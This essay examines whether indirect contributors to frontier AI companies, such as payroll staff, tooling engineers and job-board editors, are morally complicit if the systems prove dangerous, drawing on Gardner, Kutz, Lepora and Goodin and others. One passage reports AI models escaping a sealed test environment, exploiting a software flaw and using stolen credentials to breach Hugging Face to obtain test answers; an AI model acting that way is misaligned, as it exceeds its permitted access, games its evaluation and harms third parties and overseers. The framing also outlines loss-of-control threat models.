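# Moral complicity of indirect contributors to potentially dangerous AI development

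## The question and the people it concerns

Complicity is moral involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. The person or organisation that commits the wrong is the principal, and the complicit person helps, encourages or takes some lesser part. A getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery, and a garage owner who rented out the car while suspecting why the customer wanted it may be too. Philosophers disagree about what makes such people answerable and how indirect a contribution can be and still count as complicity.

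The development of artificial intelligence raises the same question on a large scale. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, depend on many people who do no AI research. These indirect contributors include people who run payroll, draft contracts or keep the computers working, and people outside the company who send it applicants. If the systems turn out to be dangerous, and the people who decided to build or release them did wrong, do the indirect contributors share the responsibility?

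### The warnings of 2026

Researchers have left AI companies with public warnings since at least 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google. In 2026 the warnings reached far more people, and some came from staff who stayed. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic equity to go. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

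According to The Next Web, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is not enough to counter the competitive pressure, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In a closing appeal quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he asked other researchers whether they wanted to start a training run for a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He also asked whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions.

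Those questions are for people who directly control the development work, such as a researcher who can decline to start a training run. A payroll clerk has no such decision to make. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* summed up the appeal as a call on "other staffers" to rethink their work, which is a wider audience than the quoted lines suggest. The dispute is over whether the appeal should reach that wider audience.

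The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend.) He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That figure is his own judgement, as The Next Web noted, not a company forecast or a measurement. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added in a personal capacity that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which would mean that the people with the most power over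 the technology are also the most worried by it.

Coxon and Hubinger had both signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, six weeks earlier. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

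The AI commentator Mowshowitz reprinted the full text of their short letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories began by saying that AI might make the future far better, but that this is not guaranteed. They said that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities advancing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

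The statement itself did not ask for a slowdown. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, only the option of one later. Some went further in their own comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down" (quoted by Mowshowitz). By signing, employees showed that they thought the risk of losing control was real while still working at one of these companies. They did not admit to taking part in a wrong, but they cannot later claim that they never considered the risk.

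### The danger, and those who doubt it

People who call frontier AI dangerous usually have one of two catastrophes in mind. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Many of the signatories worry most about this happening while AI systems are designing their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is misuse, in which people use a capable system to do harm on a huge scale, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking essential computer networks.

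The distinction between loss of control and misuse matters for complicity. Loss of control can happen without ill will from anyone, and the company that built the system is the obvious principal. In cases of misuse, another wrongdoer comes between the company and the harm. If a terrorist group uses a released model to plan an attack, the group is the principal and the company is at most its careless supplier. Someone who helped the company has then helped only a helper, unless the careless release is itself a wrong, with the company as principal.

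Some recent incidents have resembled a loss of control on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. According to Nolan, Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Models at Anthropic and Meta also escaped their test environments that year.

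People disagree about how much danger such incidents foreshadow. The Next Web noted that plenty of serious researchers put the chance of extinction far below Hubinger's figure, and that some put it at effectively zero because they do not think the field is on course for the leap in capability that the warnings assume. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about loss of control. The figures are less alike than they look, because Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years and the survey question set no deadline.

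Other doubters suspect that the warnings are meant to hype companies' products or to win rules that would shut out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the statement, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew among the signatories was sincere. That may well be true, and the equity Coxon gave up also suggests sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong about probabilities. The size of a warning's audience doesn't show that it is right either. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post, while about 6 million saw a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

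The dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe matters for indirect contributors because people can be complicit only in a wrong. If the doubters are right and no catastrophe comes, a payroll clerk at an AI company may have no wrong to share in, unless exposing people to a serious risk is wrong even when they escape harm. Two people who agree on every principle of complicity can therefore disagree about the clerk if one puts the danger at 10% and the other puts it near zero.

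### Principals, wrongs, blame and liability

The principals in AI development are usually the people who decide to build or release a system. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems," although AI tools now do much of the daily work. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, describes who those people are at Anthropic. The seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the authority to choose a majority of the board. Other employees will get shares that carry votes only on certain limited matters.

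That last provision makes the distinction slightly less clear. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. An accountant who voted to do so would be a very small part of the principal for that one decision.

Principals can also have a defence. Anthropic told the public in 2026 that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Many of its staff believe that if the company stepped aside, less careful developers would take the lead. Coxon thought this reasoning demanded "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he did not think anyone had earned that confidence. If the defence holds, the company does no wrong even though the danger is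 real, so its helpers are again not complicit, whatever they contributed.

Wrongness, blameworthiness and legal liability are also distinct. Wrongness is a judgment about an act, while blameworthiness is a judgment about the person, especially what she knew, what she intended and what choice she had. A nurse who unknowingly injects the wrong drug from a vial mislabelled at the factory may do something terrible, and many philosophers would say she acted wrongly, but it would be unreasonable to blame her. A person can also be blameworthy without causing harm, as when a would-be poisoner picks up sugar by mistake.

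Legal liability is what a court can impose under existing law. It can fall on people who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for damage its driver caused while making deliveries, and it can miss people who behaved badly. Criminal complicity generally requires a crime to assist, and developing a frontier model is currently legal. A lawyer could probably assure almost every indirect contributor that she has little to fear from the courts, but this would not tell her whether she was doing wrong.

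The moral inquiry then comes down to whether an indirect contributor shares responsibility for the principal's wrong and, if so, how much. People often confuse these questions. Someone who says her part was tiny concedes that she had a part and is arguing about its size, while someone who says that the company made the choice and she only did her job is denying that she had a part in the wrong.

### Three people

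Three invented people make the question concrete. None of them does AI research or decides what the company trains and releases.

The first is a payroll administrator at a frontier AI company. Each month she checks hours, tax codes and bonuses and sends out the salaries. Because the company pays its researchers properly, they stay, and they design and train the next model. Her work therefore contributes indirectly to the model, but it also supports everything else the company does, since she pays the cooks, the lawyers and the safety team by the same routine.

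The second is a tooling engineer, someone who builds or maintains software that researchers use. He maintains the scheduler for the company's training runs, the program that assigns jobs to machines and restarts jobs when hardware fails. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while smaller experiments compete for the same machines. When he repairs a fault that used to leave chips idle overnight, researchers finish more experiments in a week. They use the results to design the large training run, which his program also schedules. OpenAI reported a comparable effect from AI coding tools, with its researchers writing code faster and running more experiments. It also cautioned that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably will not speed up proportionally. The engineer is an employee, but someone who maintained an open-source scheduler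 in the evenings could contribute to the model in the same way.

The third person works outside the company, editing an online job board for AI. She decides which of the company's vacancies to list and writes a few lines about each. A reader sees a listing, applies, gets the job and spends the following years working on the company's models. Every step after the listing depends on somebody else's decision. The board lists jobs in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety work, which aims to make them less dangerous, as well as jobs that involve both.

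Coxon contributed directly, because he worked on the models themselves as a pretraining researcher, and linking him to them requires no theory of complicity. The other three have a real connection to the models, but it takes some tracing. That connection would justify credit as readily as blame. If scientists found a cure with the company's model, the payroll administrator might reasonably feel a little proud.

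Many people are in roughly the same position as these three, though the available counts don't show exactly how many. On the day the statement appeared, Andrew Trask used staff totals from LinkedIn to work out what share of each company had signed, and Mowshowitz reprinted the results.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn, 28 July 2026 | Signatories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
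| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These totals are approximate because they come from self-reported LinkedIn profiles. The Google figure is the least reliable, because the signatories there include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The totals also do not separate researchers from other staff, and job titles would not help much. At OpenAI, for example, people who work on pretraining and people who work on mobile software both have the title "member of technical staff."

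The job titles show that the worry had spread beyond the researchers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of names on the first day. It includes recruiters at Anthropic and at OpenAI, one of whom hires for safety research, along with sales staff, an OpenAI lawyer and several infrastructure engineers. These people are close counterparts of the invented three. About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed, but he made the count within hours of publication, so a missing signature is poor evidence of what anyone thought.

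## Complicity as causal contribution

The most natural way to connect an indirect contributor to someone else's wrong is to say that she helped bring it about. On the causal view of complicity, nobody is complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. Keeping bad company or privately hoping that a crime succeeds may be a fault, but it isn't complicity unless it affects the crime. Other theorists start from the helper's state of mind. Gideon Yaffe, whom Capps (2024) cites, asks what mental state, together with the right kind of aid, makes a helper responsible for what the other person does.

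An action contributes causally to an outcome if it is part of what brings the outcome about, whether or not the outcome depended on it. Most of the difficulty is in saying what counts as a contribution when the outcome would have happened anyway.

### Acting through a principal

*Complicity and Causality*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), begins with the Soviet dissident Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave person may have to let the lie come into the world, "but not through me." The remark seems to divide morality into two parts: a person should prevent wrongs where he can, and where he can't he should at least keep his own hands clean. The second part puzzled Gardner, because he didn't see how the lie could come through a person if it was coming whatever that person did. He concluded that it can do so only if the person contributes causally to it.

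Gardner set aside complicity after the fact, such as a company's profiting from roads that slaves built. Profiting this way may be wrong, but it did not help cause the slavery. Someone who bought an AI company's shares on the stock market after a reckless release would be in a similar position.

An obvious problem with this view is that if accomplices cause harm just as principals do, they look like principals, and complicity disappears as a separate idea. Gardner replied that accomplices differ in how they cause harm, because they "make their difference through principals". (He uses "difference" more broadly than usual, to include some acts without which the outcome would have been the same.) When a client pays a hitman to shoot an enemy, the death is a straightforward consequence of the payment, but the client hasn't killed anyone, because Gardner defines killing as causing death other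 than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child, since no other killer is involved. A parent who fails to stop a poisoner does not kill, though she may be complicit in the killing.

Torture, coercion and enslavement work the same way. Gardner called such acts "nonproxyable", a word he took from the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, because nobody can perform them through another person's actions. He thought this followed from what it is to be a rational agent. Each person answers directly for her own acts, and for other people's acts only so far as her own contribute to them. Calling the client the killer would fail to treat the hitman as a responsible person.

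If releasing a dangerous model is a wrong, the company commits it. The tooling engineer does not release the model, but he may contribute to its release by building the scheduler. Gardner accepted that a principal can be a collective whose members are its accomplices, and warned that such cases may be harder because each member's contribution is so marginal.

He also counted failures to prevent a wrong as contributions, and held that everyone has reason to care about wrongdoing by anyone. This doesn't make everyone an accomplice to everything, mostly because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. But sometimes they are well placed to prevent someone else's. A payroll administrator who found proof that executives had hidden a failed safety test, and said nothing, might contribute more by her silence than by years of processing salaries.

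### The principal's free choice

*Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes accomplice law as covering a person who intentionally helps or encourages someone else to commit a crime. A person can therefore be complicit in another's wrong by influencing the decision or by helping to carry it out. Someone who talks a man into a burglary influences him, and someone who lends him a ladder assists him. Indirect contributors to AI mostly assist. The job-board editor influences job-seekers, not the executives who decide what to release, but she assists the company by helping to staff it.

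On either route, the principal still has to choose. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré treated a free and deliberate act as breaking the causal chain behind it. On this view, someone who lends a burglar a ladder does not cause the burglary, because the burglar freely chooses to commit it. Kadish based his 1985 explanation of complicity on this idea, and Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, calls that explanation the conventional answer to why the common law has a separate doctrine for accomplices. If accomplices can't be guilty of causing the crime, the law needs another basis for convicting them. The argument would favor the payroll administrator, since her work could lead to a catastrophe only through the free choices of researchers and executives, and perhaps of a terrorist.

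Stewart (2014), in *Complicity*, collected reasons to doubt that a voluntary act breaks the causal chain from earlier acts. People readily say that both a hitman and the man who hired him caused the victim's death. Hart and Honoré treated instigation as an exception to their rule, but the philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that they never explained why it should be one. German lawyers do not let a voluntary act cut off the influence of earlier ones. Gardner thought that a hitman's change of mind after receiving his orders is causally no different from a change in the wind after someone throws a ball. These objections seem to me right about causation, because paying, persuading and equipping people are ordinary ways of getting them to act. Choosing to commit the act makes someone the principal, but it doesn't show that the helper had no effect.

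The legal philosopher Michael Moore (2007), in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability*, also denied that the principal's choice breaks the chain, but he drew a conclusion that Gardner resisted. If an accomplice truly causes the harm, Moore saw no need for a separate kind of liability to cover him. In his reply, Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, set out the reasoning behind such conclusions as a "master-argument", which runs like this for the hitman:

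1. The hitman commits a wrong by causing the victim's death.
2. The client causes the hitman to cause the death.
3. If one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third, so the client also causes the death.
4. The client therefore commits the same wrong as the hitman, as a principal.
5. So causal wrongs have no accomplices, only principals.

Moore did not accept all of this argument, and Gardner thought it invalid in several places. Gardner objected mainly to the third step, which he replaced with the weaker principle that if one thing *contributes* causally to a second, and the second to a third, the first contributes to the third. Contributing is broader than causing, since people can also enable a harm, procure it, occasion it or allow it. Gardner considered these different kinds of causal contribution, whereas Moore recognised only one kind, which can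 be more or less substantial. Moore suspected that anyone who drew Gardner's distinctions was tacitly exempting human choices from causal laws, which Gardner denied.

For Moore, the engineer and the chief executive who orders a release differ in how much they cause it, while for Gardner they also commit different kinds of wrong. Gardner's view fits the hitman case better, because the client who planned and paid for the murder may have contributed as much as the man who fired, yet only the man who fired is the killer. Neither view rules out the engineer's complicity, because on both he can be causally connected to the release.

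Even Gardner's weaker principle may count too much as a contribution when the causal chain is long. In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder contributed to her survival. It is safer to ask directly whether someone contributed to the final wrong than to check each link in the chain.

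### Causing without being needed

The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which a condition is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when more people contribute than the outcome requires. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat push a stalled car along a level road, and any two of them could move it. Without Ann, Ben and Cat would still have moved the car, and the same is true of Ben and of Cat. By the but-for test, then, none of them caused the car to move, even though nobody else was pushing.

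Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue instead for the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, on which a condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Ann's and Ben's pushes, together with the level road and the released handbrake, were enough to move the car. Ben could not have moved it alone, so Ann's push was a cause. Pairing Ben with Cat shows that their pushes were causes too. Dan stood on the pavement ready to help but never pushed, so he was not a cause.

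Richard Wright proposed the test under that name in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he was building on a largely identical test by Hart and Honoré and on the work of the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Mackie (1965) asked what experts mean when they say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They mean that it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby. Nor was it necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one too.

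The test gives a clear result for Ann, but its result for very small contributors depends on how finely one divides everyone else's contribution. If moving the car takes 100 units of force, each adult supplies 60, and a child supplies 1, then any two adults reach 120 without the child, while one adult and the child reach only 61. The child is not needed in any sufficient combination and so is not a cause. But if part of Ben's push can count as a condition in its own right, then Ann's 60 units, 39 of Ben's and the child's 1 make exactly 100, and the child is a cause.

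Moore rejects the NESS test and similar general accounts. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, answers that Moore relies too heavily on intuition, mainly his own. Gardner did not commit to Wright's version, but he thought some combination of necessity and sufficiency would work. He also held that any good theory of causation must count unneeded help as a contribution. If someone lends a burglar tools and the burglar uses them, the lender has assisted, even if the burglar would have got in without them.

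The but-for test has worse consequences in real cases. After the Second World War, a British military court tried suppliers of Zyklon B, the gas the SS used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. One defendant argued that the SS would certainly have found other means without his firm. Stewart points out that this reasoning would excuse killers as well as their suppliers, since everyone dies eventually and a murderer changes only the time and manner of death. An unneeded contribution can still be a contribution, though whether it gives anyone a reason to stop contributing is a further question.

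### Help that had no effect

Even if an unneeded contribution can count as complicity, theorists disagree about whether one with no effect can. Stewart imagines someone who sends a crowbar to a friend in prison, but it arrives after the friend has climbed the wall. Kadish's test was whether the help *could* have contributed to the crime. Stewart objects that raising the risk of something does not cause it if the risk never comes about. If the SS had shot all its prisoners at the last minute, he argues, the gas suppliers would have played no causal part in those deaths. Gardner agreed that help without effect isn't complicity. Someone whose encouragement nobody hears has at most tried to be an accomplice, though the attempt may be wrong in itself.

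Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) sets a broader test than Gardner's. It requires an act that "potentially contributes to the wrongdoing of others in some causal way", as quoted in the online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, as when someone smuggles a sniper's rifle past security for a murder. They call it potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some of the ways it might have happened. A back-up assassin makes a potentially essential contribution even if the first assassin succeeds, since the first might have missed. On Gardner's account, the back-up is complicit only if he had some actual effect, such as giving the others confidence. Such effects are often easy to find, so the two accounts differ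 mainly over help that had no effect on anyone.

Lepora and Goodin also described people who are close to a wrong without contributing to it, such as those who tacitly assent to it, forgive it afterwards, keep company with the wrongdoer or are simply nearby. A flatmate who thinks a researcher's work is reckless but never says so would be an example, as would a firm that rents the floor below the AI company's. Such people become complicit only if their behaviour contributes to a wrong, as when criminals commit another crime because they know that a neighbour won't report them.

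Critics think the causal account leaves out too much. Lindsay Farmer argues in *Aiding and abetting and causation in the commission of international crimes* that people can sustain, intensify or legitimate a wrong in ways that it would be artificial to describe as causing it. An example might be a famous scientist who lends her name to a reckless company's advisory board. Gardner could reply that her name has an effect if it reassures somebody, and that if it reassures nobody, it is hard to see what it legitimates.

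### The three cases

The payroll administrator contributes causally to the researchers' staying, and through them to the model, even if the researchers would put up with one late payment. Suppose they would tolerate one missed payday a year and leave after a second. Then any eleven of the twelve paydays are enough to keep them, and an administrator who runs one of those paydays is in the same position as Ann. October's payday is a necessary part of any set of eleven that includes it, because the other ten would not be enough. A colleague who could have stepped in that month is like Dan on the pavement.

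The tooling engineer's connection to the model is shorter because the scheduler he repaired ran the training. If he maintains the scheduler as an open-source project, his contribution depends on whether the company used his code. If the company had switched to another program before he wrote the repair, the repair would have contributed nothing to the model, regardless of what he feared or hoped.

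Whether the editor contributed to a hire depends on facts she may never learn. If nobody applied through her listing, she tried to help but didn't. If a reader saw the vacancy only on the company's own website, her listing had no effect on him. But if he saw it in both places and each would have been enough to make him apply, her listing was a cause, even though he would have applied without it. She can know that she probably contributed to some hires without knowing which. Under Lepora and Goodin's looser requirement, she would need to establish far fewer of these facts.

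Their contribution also depends on what the wrong is. If the wrong is building a dangerous system at all, each of the three may have contributed to it directly through the work just described. If it is releasing the system after a failed safety test, they helped create the system but had little to do with the decision to release it. A safety researcher whom the company found through the job board could be more involved in that decision than any of them, if his reassuring report persuaded the executives to go ahead.

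### The objection that it catches everyone

The reasoning that links the payroll administrator to the model also applies to people nobody would accuse of complicity, such as the landlord who lets the company its offices, the baker who sells the researchers breakfast, and the taxpayers who paid for the universities where they trained. Each supplied part of a set of conditions sufficient for the model. Stewart uses the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's example of a serial killer's grandmother. The murders would not have happened if the grandmother had not had children, so she counts as a cause even under the stricter but-for test.

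The objection refutes the claim that causal contribution is enough for complicity, but not the claim that it is required, since people who are not complicit can also meet a correct requirement. In his closing pages, Gardner came close to saying that contribution is enough when he defined an accomplice as someone who acts with the consequence or result that the principal commits the wrong. Earlier in the paper, though, he left questions of intention and knowledge open, and he thought that at least some justifications should be considered before deciding who is an accomplice. On his account, a causal contribution gives a person something to justify.

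Lawyers often respond by setting a threshold. *The Contribution of Complicity*, an article on English law, proposes that help should have to make a significant contribution to the crime but need not be a but-for cause. Other lawyers require a "substantial" contribution. Such a rule would presumably clear the baker, and probably the grandmother, but the words are vague and attempts to make them more precise have gone wrong. The commentary to the American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, suggested that a seller of readily available goods arguably makes no substantial contribution, because the buyer could have got them elsewhere. Stewart objects that this would exclude most accomplices. A soldier who keeps watch while his comrades rape prisoners is not innocent just because another soldier would have taken his place. If availability elsewhere doesn't count, the threshold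 can depend only on the size of the contribution, and nobody has a good way to measure whether running a payroll contributes more than letting an office.

*Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin 2023) discusses companies that sell generic goods, such as computer technology, at market rates to people who use them in grave human rights violations. The sellers have no wish to help, but their goods make the crimes easier. Their business may be as ordinary as the landlord's or the baker's, but that does not change their causal contribution, because the same computer has the same effects whether the seller keeps a shop or supplies one customer. If ordinary trade deserves protection, it must be for another reason, such as the burden of making every shopkeeper investigate her customers.

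Kadish considered that reason, writing that making people worry about what others might do as a result of their lawful acts could create "an undesirable insecurity in the conduct of ordinary affairs". But he came to think this concern did not rule out liability for reckless help. He thought the law's requirement of intention really rested on an ethic of individualism, on which people are not responsible for what others do, and he found that ethic questionable too.

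Foreseeability works better for the grandmother, who could not have known what her grandson would become. It works less well for people around an AI company. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience, and the baker across the road may well have seen it. A baker who takes such warnings seriously can foresee, at least vaguely, that feeding the researchers helps their work. Foreseeability also fails to exclude a taxpayer who funds a physics department today and follows the news, though it does exclude one who paid for it decades ago.

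The remaining option is to accept that complicity is very wide and usually very slight. The baker is complicit, but to a degree that hardly matters, and Lepora and Goodin's scale of blame gives one way of grading such differences. This avoids drawing an arbitrary line, and it is the most plausible reply as far as causation goes, because the baker's causal contribution differs from the payroll administrator's only in degree. The drawback is that "complicit" becomes a weak accusation. Calling the administrator complicit would mean only that she has something to justify, as the baker does. The baker can do so easily, because people need breakfast and refusing to sell it to them would be a poor way to make AI safer.

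## Complicity as participation without causal effect

The main rival to the causal view holds that taking part in a wrong is enough for complicity, whatever effect one's part has. The best-known version is in the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000). His central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part and a firestorm killed tens of thousands of people. Kutz thought the raid had no strategic value, which others dispute, and that no single airman made a difference, because the city would have burned just the same without him. Each airman could therefore say that he had not caused the survivors' suffering. If responsibility required causation, none of the airmen would be responsible for destroying the city.

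Kutz's answer was his Complicity Principle, which Lawson (2011) quotes in two parts in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*. Under the first, people are accountable for a wrong or harm done by others if they intentionally took part in it. Under the second, they are accountable for the harm or wrong that the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make". An airman is accountable for the burning of Dresden because he meant to do his part in the raid, wherever his own bombs fell.

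### Doing one's part

The principle depends on what it means to participate. For Kutz, people participate when they act with a participatory intention, an intention to do their part in what a group does together. He defines this part as "the task I ought to perform if we are to be successful" in reaching a shared goal. Suppose two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine. Each is the sole author of his own purchase, but both are authors of the picnic, because each went shopping for it. If the wine bottle breaks on the way, the friend who bought it still took part in the picnic.

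Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert think that people who act together must respond to one another, as two people out walking match their pace. Kutz agreed about walks, but for large organisations, where most members never meet, he required only that the members' goals overlap. He worried that a stricter definition would excuse people who say they were only doing their jobs, and crime syndicates that keep each member ignorant of the others' work.

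A participant also doesn't have to want the result. Kutz imagined a company that sells landmines to poor countries at war, and compared its vice-president for sales, an engineer and a shipping clerk. The vice-president has to promote the mines, so she can't do her job without adopting the company's aim. The engineer can describe his work as producing whatever the company sells. Described that way, he shares its aim, but he need not intend any sale to a war zone. Kutz still held him accountable, but less so than the vice-president. He placed staff like the clerk at the periphery of the company's activity.

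In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of the book, Kutz calls participation a "threshold condition", meaning that it makes a person accountable in some form but does not determine which. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks that nobody should accuse the Dresden airmen of homicide, but that they owe regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny. An airman who said he didn't care, because he had not changed the number of dead, would be morally defective. That judgment is hard to resist, and it is probably the best evidence for Kutz's view.

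In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) defended the view that people can be complicit without making a causal difference. He was responding to Gardner, who thinks that accomplices always make some difference through their principals. His example was the US government lawyers who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture did not protect many detainees. The government had already chosen an aggressive policy, so much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused. Kutz saw little basis for saying that they caused it, but he thought they were complicit. Some interrogations may even have come before the memoranda, and he suggested a limited case for complicity after the fact.

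Kutz conceded that, although a particular accomplice need not cause anything, the help must be of a kind that could have made a difference, like a second set of tools that a burglar takes along in case the first breaks. This puts him close to Lepora and Goodin, who require only a potential contribution. The lawyers are a doubtful example of complicity without causation. If interrogators relied on the memoranda, the memoranda helped to bring about the abuse, just as Ann helped to move a car that Ben and Cat could have moved without her. Kutz mostly took causing something to mean making a difference to it, which is narrower than what Gardner or Wright meant.

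### Motorists, soldiers and a sleeping look-out

Lawson thought that Kutz's principle left too many people out. Motorists together contribute to climate change, but none of them intends to, and Kutz accepted that individual polluters are not taking part in a collective act of pollution. Lawson's modified principle requires knowledge instead of intention. People are accountable for what others do if they "knowingly contribute to a harmful outcome" that everyone's contributions produce together. He considered including harms that people ought to know about, but left them out because it is unclear how much people must find out about the consequences of their actions.

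The change matters for AI because loss of control would be a harm that nobody intended. On Kutz's principle, a company's staff could still be accountable for causing it together while pursuing their shared goal of building powerful models. Lawson's principle requires no shared goal, only that they know they are contributing to the harm. But a payroll administrator knows at most that her work may add to a risk, whereas a motorist knows that emissions do harm.

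Lawson's principle covers so many people that it needs a way to grade how much each is to blame. He first asked how far a person's role commits her to treating the group's goal as worth pursuing for its own sake, and only then how much she did within that role. A shipping clerk on twelve-hour shifts may do more of the company's work than a vice-president who comes in occasionally to make a decision, but the vice-president is more to blame. In Lawson's opinion, a clerk with a family and few other job options is "almost certainly" justified in doing the job.

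Risk and unequal roles also matter when the participation view is applied to war. Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are liable to attack because they contribute to an unjust threat. By this he means that they have lost their right not to be attacked, which is different from deserving attack. Seth Lazar replied that many soldiers contribute no more than ordinary civilians do, because they work far from the fighting or never fire. One much-disputed study from the Second World War found that only 15 to 25 percent of Allied riflemen who could have shot at an exposed enemy did so. Depending on whether such small contributions are enough for liability, either many civilians are liable too or many soldiers are not.

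To escape the dilemma, Bazargan (2013, now publishing as Bazargan-Forward) argues in *Complicitous Liability in War* that soldiers are liable for taking part, whatever they contribute. The argument starts from a bank robbery in which the robbers plan to kill the witnesses. Their look-out falls asleep, and her presence has no effect on the robbery. Bazargan thinks a bystander could permissibly shoot her if that were the only way to stop the murders, though it would be wrong to shoot an uninvolved passer-by for the same purpose. If that is right, she is answerable for what the others are about to do even though she contributes nothing to it.

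Bazargan changed Kutz's definition to cover people who don't care about the group's goal. A participant need only intend to act in a role whose function is to contribute to what the group does, so a soldier who only wants his pay still participates in the war. The more a role is supposed to contribute, the more accountable its holder is. A soldier is therefore much more accountable than a taxpayer, even if the soldier ends up contributing nothing.

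Soldiers who reasonably but wrongly think their war is just are not excused either. They know that wars kill people and that their own side may be in the wrong, so by joining they gamble with innocent lives and are liable if their side turns out to be in the wrong. Someone who joins an AI company after hearing its own researchers warn of catastrophe might be taking a similar gamble. Bazargan's conclusions about killing concern stopping an attack, and nothing like them follows for office workers, but the account of participation still applies.

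### Looking for the missing cause

The philosopher Björn Petersson objected that the standard examples of participation without causation do involve causation. Kutz inferred that no airman caused the suffering in Dresden, since none made a difference to it. This assumes that causes must make a difference, and Petersson argued that the inference fails whether or not that is true. If it is false, as Moore and others hold, an airman who made no difference may still have been a cause. If it is true, an airman can still have made a difference to how and when the city burned, since without his bomber Dresden would have burned, but not in exactly the same way. So no airman can deny causing the destruction on the ground that he made no difference.

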